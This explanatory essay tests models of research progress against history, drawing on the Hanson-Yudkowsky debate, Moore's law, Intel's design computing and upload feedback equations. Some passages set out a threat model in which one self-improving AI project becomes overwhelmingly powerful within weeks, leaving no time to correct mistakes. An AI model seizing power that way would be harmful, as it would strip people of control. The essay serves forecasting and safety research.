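# Testing models of research progress against history and against counterfactual hardware timelines

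## What a model of research progress claims, and how the dispute over testing one began

A model of research progress, or progress model, is a rule that relates the inputs of research, such as time, people, money or computing power, to the rate at which a technology improves. Economists build such models to explain growth, and people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) use them to estimate how fast technology would improve if machines did the research. But several quite different models can match the same historical record. Their predictions differ only under conditions that the record does not contain, such as research done by machines.

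Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued over this problem on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments. "Foom" is their nickname for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

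### Computing power as a function of time

The simplest progress model has a single input, the date. Moore's law is the observed regular doubling of the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip, and writers on AI often use the name loosely for the exponential growth of computing power in general. With a doubling time of 18 months, the figure Yudkowsky used in the debate, the model is

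$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{t/1.5}$$

where $C_0$ is the computing power at the start and $t$ is the number of years since then. After 18 months the exponent is 1 and computing power has doubled. After three years it has quadrupled, and after ten it has grown about 102-fold.

To turn the doubling time into a yearly rate, set $t = 1$. That gives $2^{1/1.5} \approx 1.59$, or growth of 59% a year. (Dividing 100% by one and a half years gives 67%, which is too high because it ignores compounding.) In general, a quantity that doubles every $T$ years grows each year by the fraction

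$$g = 2^{1/T} - 1, \qquad \text{and conversely} \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}.$$

A quantity that grows 41% a year doubles about every two years. Modest differences in doubling time have a large effect over a decade. Doubling every 24 months produces 32-fold growth in ten years, compared with 102-fold growth when doubling every 18 months.

This model doesn't include people, so taken literally it implies that chips would have improved on schedule even if no engineers had worked on them, which nobody believes. It can still forecast well as long as the engineers, factories and money behind the trend continue much as before. Yudkowsky, who was dismissive of Moore's law as a guide to the future, wrote in 2008 that he would not bet against someone who simply extended the curve to 2015.

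### Effort, elasticity and two kinds of time

A more realistic model includes research effort, the amount of research labour that goes into a technology. Research effort depends on the number of researchers, their hours and how fast they think. A laboratory doubles its research effort if it hires a second team as good as its first, or if it gets its one team to think twice as fast.

Whether those two doublings are worth the same is already disputed. Hanson pointed out that economists' simplest models treat labour as a single aggregate of headcount, hours, training and speed of thought. Yudkowsky replied that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, although both total 10,000 researcher-years. Later discoveries build on earlier ones, so extra researchers would still have to wait for the earlier results.

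The elasticity of one quantity with respect to another is the percentage by which the first changes when the second changes by one percent. If one percent more research effort speeds up progress by half a percent, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the effort makes progress about 1.4 times as fast ($2^{0.5}$).

Given an elasticity, it is easy to build a model that fits the curve of Moore's law without using the date. In an example with invented numbers, the total ever spent on chip research doubles every year and computing power doubles every 18 months, so computing power rises as total spending to the power 2/3. Each doubling of computing power requires total spending to grow 2.8-fold, which means returns are diminishing. As long as total spending keeps doubling every year, this model makes the same forecasts as the calendar model, which uses only the date. If yearly spending instead stays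 at its latest level, the calendar model still predicts a doubling in 18 months, but the spending model predicts that the next doubling will take about 2.6 years and the one after that about 7.5. Models that predict the same data over the observed range are observationally equivalent over that range, as these two are until spending levels off.

Yudkowsky raised the spending interpretation during the debate, but another one mattered more to him. It depends on the distinction between calendar time, which clocks measure, and subjective time, which researchers experience. A simulated researcher running at a hundred times human speed would experience a century of subjective time in one calendar year. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post of December 2008, Yudkowsky observed that the record of Moore's law fits both kinds of time equally well. Every chip designer had thought at human speed, so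 18 calendar months were also 18 subjective months. If researchers thought twice as fast, and their instruments and factories also ran twice as fast, the next doubling would take nine calendar months if progress depends on subjective time, but still 18 if it depends on calendar time.

This last step is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different, such as "had the engineers thought twice as fast, the chips would have arrived sooner." A counterfactual hardware timeline is an imagined history in which computers improved earlier, later, faster or slower than they did. Yudkowsky proposed one in a comment to Hanson, asking whether Moore's law would have continued at the same pace after 1970 if the computers of that year had already been able to run a human-equivalent researcher in real time.

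### The exchange of 2008

The dispute over testing began in a conversation at a conference in Oxford, when Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted the growth curves already observed. Yudkowsky later wrote that this surprised him, because it had never occurred to him that his view of intelligence ought to produce numbers. He thought it could support a claim that progress should speed up at some point, but not a claim that a doubling time would halve.

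Hanson opened the online exchange on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries, and Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help to build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds would avoid the same outcome. Yudkowsky thought the comparison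 hopeless because Engelbart's inventions had done too little to speed up Engelbart's own engineering for the loop to sustain itself. One failed team is weak evidence about machines that can redesign themselves, but it is a reason not to assume that every loop of improvement takes off.

Hanson based his own forecast on abstractions that economists had developed to study growth and innovation and had tried out on many cases. He argued that growth is steady for long stretches until a new, faster mode takes over. He counted four such changes: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000, and industry about 200. Machine intelligence could bring a fifth, with a transition of a few years at most and an economy that doubles every week to every month. Within the new mode, he expected many developers to share methods and content, so that the whole sector would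 advance together. He distrusted arguments from a single feedback loop. Dozens of factors usually speed one another up, he wrote, and still produce only ordinary exponential growth, because a runaway requires a loop much stronger than everything that dampens it. Four transitions are a small sample, and Hanson put the chance that the pattern would not roughly continue at between a quarter and a half.

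Yudkowsky held that AI would change the process those abstractions summarise. Human thought was a main cause of Moore's law, and all the statistics came from a period when human thought ran at one speed. Anyone who extends the curve past the arrival of faster or better-designed minds is assuming that a result will stay the same after its cause has changed. He also argued that AI would introduce a new kind of feedback. Throughout recorded history, human brains stayed roughly constant while they produced knowledge and technology, and none of that output went into redesigning the brains. An AI that improves its own design would close the loop. He compared this to a bond, whose owner's wealth grows linearly if they spend the interest each year and exponentially if they reinvest it. Technology already improves exponentially without this feedback, so adding it should produce either something faster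 still or not much at all. An optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster), for example, can speed itself up once but then has no more improvements to make. A smooth and moderate acceleration would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which Yudkowsky considered unlikely.

Yudkowsky also conceded that such equations could not describe a real self-improving AI, and he kept his prediction qualitative. That makes his view hard to test against growth data, which was Hanson's original complaint. In the transcript of a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo makes a related complaint. He argues that in his early writings Yudkowsky relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, an optimiser applied to itself, and paid too little attention to how messy it becomes in contact with the real world.

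### What hung on it

Although their exchange was heated, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly to humans. By Hanson's account, their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Both figures were judgements about which kind of model to trust, not outputs of a progress model.

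"Gradual" can therefore mislead as a label for Hanson's side. An economy that doubles every 16 years grows by 4.4% a year, and one that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold a year. His future was gradual in the sense that many firms and machines would advance together, under institutions that carry over from the present. In the future Yudkowsky feared, one project could pull away from the rest of the world within weeks. Nobody could count on a warning or on time to correct a mistake, and nearly everything would depend on the goals that builders had given the first self-improving machine. People who hold Hanson's view have reason to work on competition, law and the sharing of gains. On Yudkowsky's view, the first priority is designing the machine's goals, which have to be right before it starts to improve itself.

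In December the argument turned to method. Hanson asked people to show that a theory works on familiar matters before applying it to distant ones, and Yudkowsky answered that familiar data often fit several theories at once. He also asked how much chip engineers would gain or lose with computers from another decade. When he asked this about 1970, Hanson cited his own 1998 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he called an early and crude attempt. Yudkowsky objected that the paper's machine workers become cheaper and more numerous but never think faster than people. Hanson replied that he had written elsewhere about communities of faster minds, and that a company like Intel weighs a worker's speed against salary and experience, so a model that includes only speed "misses an awful lot".

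In his closing post, Hanson wrote that the main disagreement was over how much AI depends on deep insights about its overall design. Even twenty insights in a row that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it only by about a million, and he thought one project would need far more than that to overtake the world. He had seen no sign of such a sequence in AI research. By 8 December, Yudkowsky was writing that both of them felt worn out and would probably not finish.

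They did not settle the debate, but Yudkowsky returned to the question of testing in 2013. His *New report* presented a long paper as the debate's successor and proposed that each side write down its assumed returns on investment in intelligence as explicit curves, so that each could state which curves it believed past observations had already falsified. This was a considerable move towards Hanson, since the idea of checking his theory against growth data had surprised Yudkowsky five years earlier.

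Any test of models of research progress has to begin by checking which ones the historical record rules out. If several survive, one can compare what they predict would have happened with slower or faster computers, since models that fit the same history may differ in these predictions. One also has to distinguish a fitted model, which someone has adjusted until it matched the record, from a constrained one, whose rivals the record has eliminated.

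## Chip engineers with older or newer computers

Yudkowsky's question about engineers with computers from another decade concerned Intel, then the largest maker of computer processors. A commenter, Tim Tyler, kept telling him that Moore's law was already a loop of self-improvement, because chip engineers use computers to design chips. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring the loop's strength by changing the engineers' computers and seeing how the rate of improvement changed.

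He described two cases, both set in 2008. In one, Intel's engineers may use only the kind of computer available in 1998. In the other, they receive computers from 2018 in sealed black boxes, so they gain ten years of computing power without learning how anyone achieved it. Without the seal, they could copy the designs, and the experiment would no longer isolate the effect of computing power.

Yudkowsky guessed that "not all that much happens". The doubling time might go from 18 months to 19 with the old computers and to 17 with the new ones. He didn't think computing power was the resource that limited Intel's research, and he supposed the company spent little on it compared with salaries and factories. He would consider it far off to say that the old computers would cut progress to the number of transistors engineers were adding each year in 1998, or that the new ones would shorten the doubling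 time to 1.8 months. He had never worked at Intel, and he invited corrections from anyone who had.

Tyler thought this was the wrong calculation. He granted that Intel's chips had only a minor direct effect on productivity inside Intel, but argued that they also help people elsewhere write the software and build the equipment that Intel buys, so an experiment on Intel alone misses most of the feedback loop. His objection is fair if the result is taken as the strength of the whole loop, though the experiment can still measure Intel's part of it.

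### A former Intel employee replies

Jed Harris had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, which develops manufacturing methods, and he ran an AI laboratory there. He replied in the comments that more computing power does speed up progress, that the relationship is probably close to linear, and that "the multiplier is not small".

Harris's first example was the critical path, the slowest route a signal has to complete within one tick of a chip's clock. This route limits the speed of the whole chip. Engineers simulate the physics of the circuit to find the route and check their repairs to it, and a more realistic simulation lets them use smaller safety margins. They have to repeat this work when they shrink a design, because the physics changes with size and a different route may become the slowest. Harris said that the available computing power usually limited the quality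 of these simulations.

In Harris's second example, a colleague worked out how to watch the activity inside a chip with a scanning electron microscope, because electric charges in the chip disturb the microscope's beam. The colleague had to write a lot of software to coordinate the microscope, the images and the chip. With this tool he found the source of serious manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose. Harris thought that much of chip-making worked this way, and that progress was often limited by how quickly people could try out and revise new computer-based tools. Faster computers help partly because people can then use software that runs inefficiently but is easy to change.

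He added that Intel couldn't in general replace fast processors with a larger number of slow ones. Few programmers knew how to divide a simulation among many processors, and the resulting programs were much harder to modify.

When Yudkowsky asked roughly how large the effect would be, Harris separated chip design from process development. He was moderately sure that the speed of design cycles would scale closely with computing power, so computers from ten years ahead would make them hundreds of times faster. As support, he noted that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex. This support is weaker than it looks, because companies that kept to a fixed schedule and ran as much simulation as would fit into it would have produced the same record even if the extra simulation had helped very little.

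Process development needs many physical experiments, most of which would take as long as before. Harris suspected that more computing power would have helped here too, but he had never been a process designer, so he assumed "very conservatively" that it would have no effect. This assumption matters because the manufacturing process determines how many transistors fit on a chip. If computing power doesn't speed up process development, Moore's law in the strict sense of transistor count hardly changes, which is close to Yudkowsky's answer.

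On this assumption, the gain would have gone into what designers did with their transistors, which a doubling time for transistors does not measure. Harris saw no commercial sense in releasing nearly the same chip hundreds of times more often. Because experiments would be easier, he expected Intel to try more radical designs, such as chips without a central clock, chips that compute with probabilities or with values other than 0 and 1, and chips with far more components active at once (in 2008 only about a tenth changed state on any clock tick). With hundreds of times less computing power, designers would have left wide margins against timing errors and produced new designs much more slowly. They would also have put several simple processors on one chip much sooner, because a single large one would have been too hard to design.

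Yudkowsky told Harris he had not known that Intel depended so heavily on physical simulation. Earlier in the thread, he had named the physics of new chip technologies as the one area where old computers might cause trouble.

### Turning the guesses into elasticities

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky kept changing what he meant by "recursion", and Yudkowsky restated the test as an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system. If Intel were given much more or much less computing power, would its progress speed up or slow down "tremendously", or would the effects be small and "fractional"? A tremendous effect would make it plausible that Moore's law is exponential mainly because each generation of computers helps to design the next. If the effects were fractional, there must be another explanation. Yudkowsky suggested that customers might respond only to the ratio between a new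 chip and an old one, so Intel spends only enough to reach a certain multiple.

Hanson answered that he didn't know where the line was between "tremendous" and "fractional". He said Yudkowsky might be able to define it in a very simple model, but he didn't see how to extend the definition to realistic models.

The simple definition is an elasticity. If the engineers' computing power changes by a factor $k$, and the doubling time goes from $T_0$ to $T_1$, the speed of progress changes by the factor $T_0/T_1$, and its elasticity with respect to computing power is

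$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(T_0/T_1)}{\ln k}.$$

Ten years of doubling every 18 months makes $k$ about 102 for the computers of 2018, and about 1/102 for those of 1998. A slowdown from 18 months to 19 then gives $\varepsilon = \ln(18/19)/\ln(1/102) \approx 0.012$, and a speed-up to 17 months gives nearly the same number. If progress were proportional to computing power, the elasticity would be 1. As an illustration, these are the doubling times that different elasticities imply:

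| Elasticity | With computers of 1998 | With computers of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 19 months | 17 months |
| 0.1 | 29 months | 11 months |
| 0.5 | 15 years | 1.8 months |
| 1 | 152 years | 5 days |

The two answers that Yudkowsky considered far off imply different elasticities. A doubling time of 1.8 months with future computers implies an elasticity of 0.5. Adding transistors at the absolute rate of 1998 implies an elasticity of 1, because percentage growth would at first be about a hundred times slower. Someone could reject both answers and still believe in an elasticity of 0.1, which is eight times Yudkowsky's own figure. With that elasticity, the old computers would lengthen the doubling time by almost a year.

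The table also assumes that the elasticity stays the same across a hundredfold change, which may not be true. Suppose every 18-month generation includes one month when everybody waits for the computers. Machines 102 times as fast would remove nearly all of that month and leave 17 months, as Yudkowsky guessed. Machines 102 times slower would stretch that month to 102 months, and the generation would take about ten years. His guess of 19 months for the old computers therefore requires engineers to find a way around slow machines. He thought Intel would do this by connecting many old computers into clusters, paying more for them but losing little time. Harris had denied that many slow processors could generally do the work of a fast one.

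Hanson's doubt about realistic models is harder to answer, because an elasticity relates one input to one output, and Harris had described several outputs. He put the elasticity close to 1 for the speed of design cycles, cautiously assumed 0 for process development, and gave no number for how adventurous the designs would be. "The effect of computing power on Moore's law" depends on how much each of these outputs matters.

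Harris also found the original comparison awkward because Intel's real computers improve every year while the imagined ones stay fixed. He preferred to imagine engineers whose computers are always ten years ahead of their time, or always ten years behind. This creates a feedback loop. If Intel had imported computers from the future starting in the mid-1980s, and they had sped up its work, later imports would have been better than the computers in our own history and would have sped up the work even more.

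A small calculation illustrates how much this matters. With a steady doubling time of $T$ months, ten years contain $120/T$ doublings, so the imported computers are $2^{120/T}$ times as powerful as the local ones. The doubling time then has to satisfy

$$T = 18 \cdot 2^{-120\,\varepsilon/T}.$$

At Yudkowsky's elasticity of 0.012, the solution is again about 17 months, and at 0.05 it is about 13 months. Above roughly 0.08, no constant doubling time is possible, because each speed-up widens the gap between the local and imported machines enough to cause a larger speed-up. For engineers who are always ten years behind, the minus sign becomes a plus, and the feedback reduces the slowdown. Even with an elasticity of 1, the doubling time is 65 months, compared with 152 years in the table, because in a slower history a ten-year-old computer is only 3.6 times weaker than a new one. Two people who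 agree on the elasticity could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of 28 if they have different versions of the experiment in mind.

Harris thought an uneven speed-up could have stranger results. If faster simulation had let Intel exploit some quantum effect by 2000, and the engineers of 1990 had received the resulting chips, their designs might have developed differently, and no single growth rate would describe the outcome.

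### When single processors stopped getting much faster

Researchers can't give the engineers of 1990 newer computers, but one part of computing power did change abruptly. For decades, each generation of processors carried out a single sequence of instructions much faster than the one before. Around 2005 this growth in serial speed levelled off, largely because faster clocks produced more heat than a chip could shed, and manufacturers began putting several processors, called cores, on each chip instead. This comes close to a natural experiment, a historical event that changes one input while leaving others nearly unchanged.

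Yudkowsky reasoned that if Intel needed fast processors because parallel software was so hard to write, as Harris argued, then the end of rising serial speed should have hurt Intel. He asked Harris whether he would predict a slowdown in Moore's law, either immediately or within five to ten years. Another commenter thought that, under Harris's theory, Moore's law should break down if parallel software stayed poor. If parallel software became good, Intel could buy more machines and move ahead of schedule. Only a narrow range of improvement in parallel software would keep the old pace going, and the commenter thought it implausible that the actual improvement would fall within that range.

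Harris expected Intel to get nearly full value from additional cores for the next ten years, rather than a general slowdown. He thought trouble would come when engineers needed a fundamentally new way of simulating chips, but he couldn't name past examples of such changes or say when the next would come. This qualification is reasonable, but it makes his theory much harder to refute.

No sharp break followed. *Moore's Law* (Stettler and Krishnapura, 2016), an article by two senior Intel technologists, gives 150 million transistors for a 2004 processor. For the years up to 2015, it lists one successor with 1.35 billion transistors and a larger server processor with 5.5 billion. The implied doubling time is about 42 months using the first successor and about 25 months using the second, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of chip.

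Transistor density, the number per square millimetre, avoids part of this problem because a manufacturer can't raise it by making the chip bigger. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) uses the densest product of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild, where Gordon Moore worked before he co-founded Intel, and then from Intel. Two successive exponential curves fitted to these data show density doubling every 17 months at first and every 33 months from 1973. All the values since 1999 lay well above the second curve. If serial speed had tightly limited the whole process, the later values should have dropped below that curve within a few years of 2005.

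However, Burg and Ausubel also found that exponential curves fit the data poorly and that a series of six S-shaped waves fits better. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for three or more. Because plateaus are so common, a pause or burst of a few years is weak evidence about the effect of serial speed. They also report that the miniaturisation of transistors has slowed considerably since 2000, which is about five years too early for the end of serial speed growth to be the cause. Difficulties with the most advanced manufacturing processes came later, within or soon after the period that Yudkowsky had asked about, but Burg and Ausubel link these to manufacturing, where the patterns on a chip had become smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them. Their series stops in 2013 because Intel no longer publishes the technical details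 needed to extend it.

A larger problem with using this episode to test Yudkowsky's guess is that serial speed levelled off while the total computing power available to designers kept growing. According to Stettler and Krishnapura, Intel's computing capacity for chip design grew 46-fold between 2004 and 2015, doubling about every two years. Fast growth in the number of processors therefore replaced fast growth in the speed of each one. This counts against the claim that Intel needed ever faster single processors to keep going, but it does not show how much Intel would have lost if its total computing power had stopped growing.

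The switch was easier than Harris's first comments suggested, because much of the work consists of jobs that don't have to wait for one another. *High Performance Computing for Silicon Design* (Nallapa, Austin and colleagues, 2009), published a few months after the thread, reports that each Intel chip design required more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for several quarters, and that Intel had 65,000 servers for design alone. Sending separate jobs to separate machines doesn't require ingenious parallel software. This also weakens the commenter's argument about a narrow range, since parallel software didn't have to improve at exactly the right rate for these jobs.

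Other work loses efficiency when it is split across many cores. Stettler and Krishnapura give the example of calculating, atom by atom, how current responds to voltage in a very small transistor. A ten-point curve would take nearly 15 years on a single core and takes about a day on 20,000 cores. If the work divided perfectly, it would take less than seven hours, so roughly three quarters of the added capacity is lost, but the calculation becomes practical. Serial speed also still has some value. In tests reported in Intel's *Increasing EDA Performance & Throughput* (EDA is software for designing chips), processors with a higher clock speed did up to 14% more work per core on the most urgent design tasks.

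A steady pace might also hide a loss if the industry was working to a timetable. Chip companies planned against a shared roadmap, and on Yudkowsky's alternative explanation Intel would spend whatever it took to reach the next multiple. The end of serial speed growth would then raise costs instead of causing delays. Intel's published costs don't show a large jump. *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy* (Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the capacity of Intel's design data centres grew 35-fold between 2010 and 2024. Total spending on them peaked in 2022 at about double its 2010 level, but by 2024 it was only 33% above that level, and the cost of a unit of capacity had fallen by 96%. These figures begin five years after serial speed levelled off and cover only data centres, so they would miss both an early shock and the cost of rewriting software. They also leave out the engineers,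 and if companies kept to the timetable by employing more researchers, as the semiconductor industry was doing throughout these decades, a stable doubling time would hide that too.

### How much computing power chip-making uses

Yudkowsky guessed that Intel spends a small share of its income on computing and suggested asking someone there, and Intel's own figures support his guess. In its annual report on information technology, Intel (2025) put its total IT spending, including office systems, at between 1.6% and 2.1% of revenue from 2022 to 2024.

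In the simplest economic models, if a company uses its inputs efficiently and spends 2% of its budget on one of them, its elasticity of output with respect to that input is about 0.02. This is close to Yudkowsky's 0.012, but the agreement is weak evidence for his figure. The rule concerns ordinary output, and for the speed of research the relevant budget is the research budget, of which computing is a larger share. The rule also holds only for small changes. If design computing costs half a percent of revenue, and engineers had to replace each machine with 102 old ones at the same price per machine, computing would cost about half of revenue. Computing takes a small share of Intel's income partly because it has become so cheap, and the thought experiment makes it much more expensive.

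Krishnapura and colleagues report that Intel's design engineers run more than 308 million computing jobs a week, each lasting from a few seconds to several days. Computing capacity has grown fastest for tapeout, the last stage of design, when engineers turn a finished layout into instructions for making the masks used to print the circuit with light. That capacity grew 631-fold between 2005 and 2024, or about 40% a year.

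Much of the work at this stage is computational lithography. Light blurs at the scale of modern transistors, so engineers calculate distorted mask patterns that will print as the intended shapes. In 2009 a single complex layer of a chip already required 16,000 correction jobs, according to Nallapa and colleagues. NVIDIA, which makes processors for graphics and AI, said in 2024 that a typical set of masks could take 30 million or more hours of processor time, or about 3,400 years on one processor. The company also describes this step as a traditional bottleneck in bringing new manufacturing processes to market. It was promoting its own hardware as the remedy, so "bottleneck" may be an exaggeration, but the amount of computing is consistent with what Intel reports about its own work.

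Stettler and Krishnapura go further and conclude that keeping up with Moore's law would be impossible without supercomputers. They write that simulations once took minutes or hours on a desk-side workstation, when engineers could draw a transistor in two dimensions and apply classical physics. Transistors are now three-dimensional, and a single stray atom can affect how they behave, so some simulations need quantum mechanics. This is direct testimony that engineers couldn't produce modern designs using the unchanged design process of 2004. However, Intel sells supercomputer processors and so has a commercial interest in the claim. The claim is also about having no supercomputers at all, so we can't infer from it how much progress would slow if Intel had half as many.

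The growth in use doesn't show that either. Intel's design capacity rose 35-fold between 2010 and 2024, and nothing suggests that its chips were improving 35 times as fast by the end. Extra computing power may make little difference, and engineers may use it because it is cheap. Or it may make a great deal of difference, but each generation of chips needs so much more simulation than the last that the extra power only keeps the schedule steady. Both explanations fit the record, though the first implies an elasticity near 0 and the second could allow one near 1. Choosing between them would require comparing similar design teams that had different amounts of computing power at the same date.

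Intel reports spending 19 fewer weeks on a design before the first physical chip exists, and Krishnapura and colleagues write that better-matched servers made product design and validation 25 to 30% faster. Neither figure comes with the change in computing power needed to calculate an elasticity, and both are claims by the department that supplied the computers. Still, a gain of that size from a better choice of servers is hard to reconcile with the idea that a hundredfold change in computing power would shift an 18-month cycle by one month, at least for the design half of the work.

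Lithography illustrates how older computers might have affected chip engineering. AnandTech's *NVIDIA's cuLitho to Speed Up Computational Lithography for 2nm and Beyond* gives NVIDIA's estimate that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, was using 40,000 processor-based systems for computational lithography, drawing 35 megawatts. If each machine were 102 times weaker but used the same power, the same calculations would need about four million systems and 3.6 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. TSMC would be very unlikely to build that. Its engineers would more likely use cruder corrections and accept larger transistors or more defective chips, so part of the loss would be more expensive, lower-quality chips rather than a delay to the next generation.

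## Researchers who run on the chips they design

Faster computers speed up some of the work of Intel's engineers, but not their thinking. In the second half of *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky removed this limit by imagining that the engineers are uploads, simulated human brains running on the chips that their own factories produce, so that each new chip makes them think faster. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and thought it left out the most interesting possibility, better-designed minds. But it is simple enough to solve exactly, and the solution depends on a question about the past that we can't answer from the history of computing.

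### Two laws that fit one history

The calendar law ties the exponential growth of computing power to the date, while the subjective-time law ties it to the time that researchers experience. Every chip so far has been designed at human speed, so even a perfect record of those chips would fit both laws.

A single formula covers these two laws and everything between them. If researchers think $v$ times as fast as humans, let the doubling time in calendar months be

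$$T = \frac{18}{v^{\eta}}$$

where $\eta$ is the elasticity of progress with respect to thinking speed. The calendar law is $\eta = 0$ and the subjective-time law is $\eta = 1$. At $\eta = 0.5$, researchers who think four times as fast would halve the doubling time. All the historical data come from $v = 1$, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so every value of $\eta$ predicts the same 18 months. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the available data could in principle determine its value. The record of chips designed by humans doesn't make $\eta$ identifiable.

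Yudkowsky therefore chose between the laws on causal grounds. Chips improve because people think, test and build, and the passing of calendar time contributes nothing by itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, written after the debate, supported this with an extreme case. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he argued that physics should allow thinking at least a million times faster than ours. Minds at that speed would experience a year every 31 seconds. Under the calendar law, they would still need 18 calendar months, or 1.5 million subjective years, to double the speed of their computers.

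That is a good reason to reject $\eta = 0$, but it doesn't show that $\eta$ is 1. At $\eta = 0.1$, a millionfold increase in thinking speed would shorten the doubling time from 18 months to about four and a half months, which also avoids the absurdity.

### From steady doubling to infinite speed

Yudkowsky worked out the case $\eta = 1$. Let $y$ be the subjective time that the researchers have accumulated and $s$ the speed of their computers. He wrote the subjective-time law as a research curve $R$, which gives the computer speed reached after any amount of research:

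$$s = R(y) = e^{y}.$$

One unit of $y$ is the time computers take to become $e$ (about 2.72) times as fast. If their speed doubles every 18 months, that is $18/\ln 2$, or about 26 months.

For humans, subjective time equals calendar time, so $y = t$ and $s = e^t$, which is the ordinary Moore's law. Uploads running at speed $s$ accumulate subjective time $s$ times as fast as a clock does:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s = e^{y}.$$

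Moving the terms in $y$ to one side gives $e^{-y}\,dy = dt$. Integrating both sides gives $e^{-y} = C - t$, where $C$ is a constant, and therefore

$$y = -\ln(C - t), \qquad s = \frac{1}{C - t}.$$

If the uploads start at human speed when $t = 0$, then $C = 1$. As $t$ approaches 1, after about 26 calendar months, the denominator approaches zero and the computers' speed would grow without limit.

Yudkowsky also described the process in steps. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. This total is longer than the equation's because the researchers keep their old speed until each doubling is complete. In the equation, they move to better chips continuously, so they speed up even during the first doubling and finish it in 13 months. The table gives the calendar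 months needed to reach each speed.

| Computer speed relative to the start | Human researchers | Uploads, upgraded after each doubling | Uploads, upgraded continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 36 | 27 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 54 | 31.5 | 22.7 |
| 64 | 108 | 35.4 | 25.6 |
| 1,024 | 180 | 35.96 | 25.9 |

A smaller elasticity delays the infinity but does not remove it. If $\eta$ stays constant, the continuous version reaches infinity after $26/\eta$ months, which is a little over four years for $\eta = 0.5$ and almost 22 years for $\eta = 0.1$.

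To show that this was a strong feedback loop, Yudkowsky repeated his experiment with chips from the future. If the uploads received chips from six doublings ahead but no new knowledge, their rate of progress in calendar time would rise 64-fold, and the doubling time would fall from 18 months to about nine days. He had guessed that even larger increases in computing power would save Intel's human engineers only one month. However, the factor of 64 follows from the assumption that research proceeds at the speed of the chips, so it provides no separate evidence for that assumption.

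The equations predate the debate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, in which successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, reaching infinity after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later published the same pair of equations that Yudkowsky used, with "world knowledge" in place of subjective time. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, also gave a version he considered more realistic, in which humans work at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more. If $V$ is the computers' contribution relative to the humans', knowledge grows at the rate $1 + V$ and the doubling time is $18/(1+V)$ months.

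This version also reaches infinity at a finite date, but for a long time it looks like the ordinary Moore's law. Ten years before that date, the computers contribute 1% as much as the humans, and the doubling time is 17.8 months. Five years before, it is still 16.2 months. Chip density has historically risen in bursts separated by plateaus, so nobody could have detected such a small change. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) identifies the same problem in a recent model of this type, whose equation can't be used to determine how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth.

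### Why the infinity is not a forecast

Yudkowsky did not expect infinite speed, which would require physical laws unlike the ones we know. The infinity appears because the equation lets $R(y) = e^y$ continue forever, and nearly all of this extrapolation happens just before the infinite date. One day before that date, the uploads have lived through about 14 subjective years and run about 800 times as fast as humans. One second before it, they have lived through 39 years and run 68 million times as fast. We can therefore discard the infinity and keep most of the acceleration, provided that Moore's law would have continued for about another 14 years with human researchers.

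His own example of an interruption was a plateau in which chips designed by human engineers would stop improving in 2020 and start again in 2030 after a hard-won breakthrough. Uploads would need ten subjective years to overcome the same obstacle. If they had started at human speed in 2008, they would reach it after 12 subjective years, or eight doublings, and would be running 256 times as fast as humans. The plateau would then last two calendar weeks. If they had started at human speed in 2020 instead, it would last the full ten years.

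A permanent ceiling would stop the acceleration, and the uploads would keep running at whatever speed they had reached. Yudkowsky told Hanson in the comments that a process of this kind could "bottleneck for a billion years" if its output was flat or bounded.

His method works for any research curve. One estimates how chips would have improved in human hands, and then solves $dy/dt = R(y)$. The calendar time needed to accumulate a given amount of subjective time $Y$ is

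$$t = \int_{0}^{Y} \frac{dy}{R(y)}.$$

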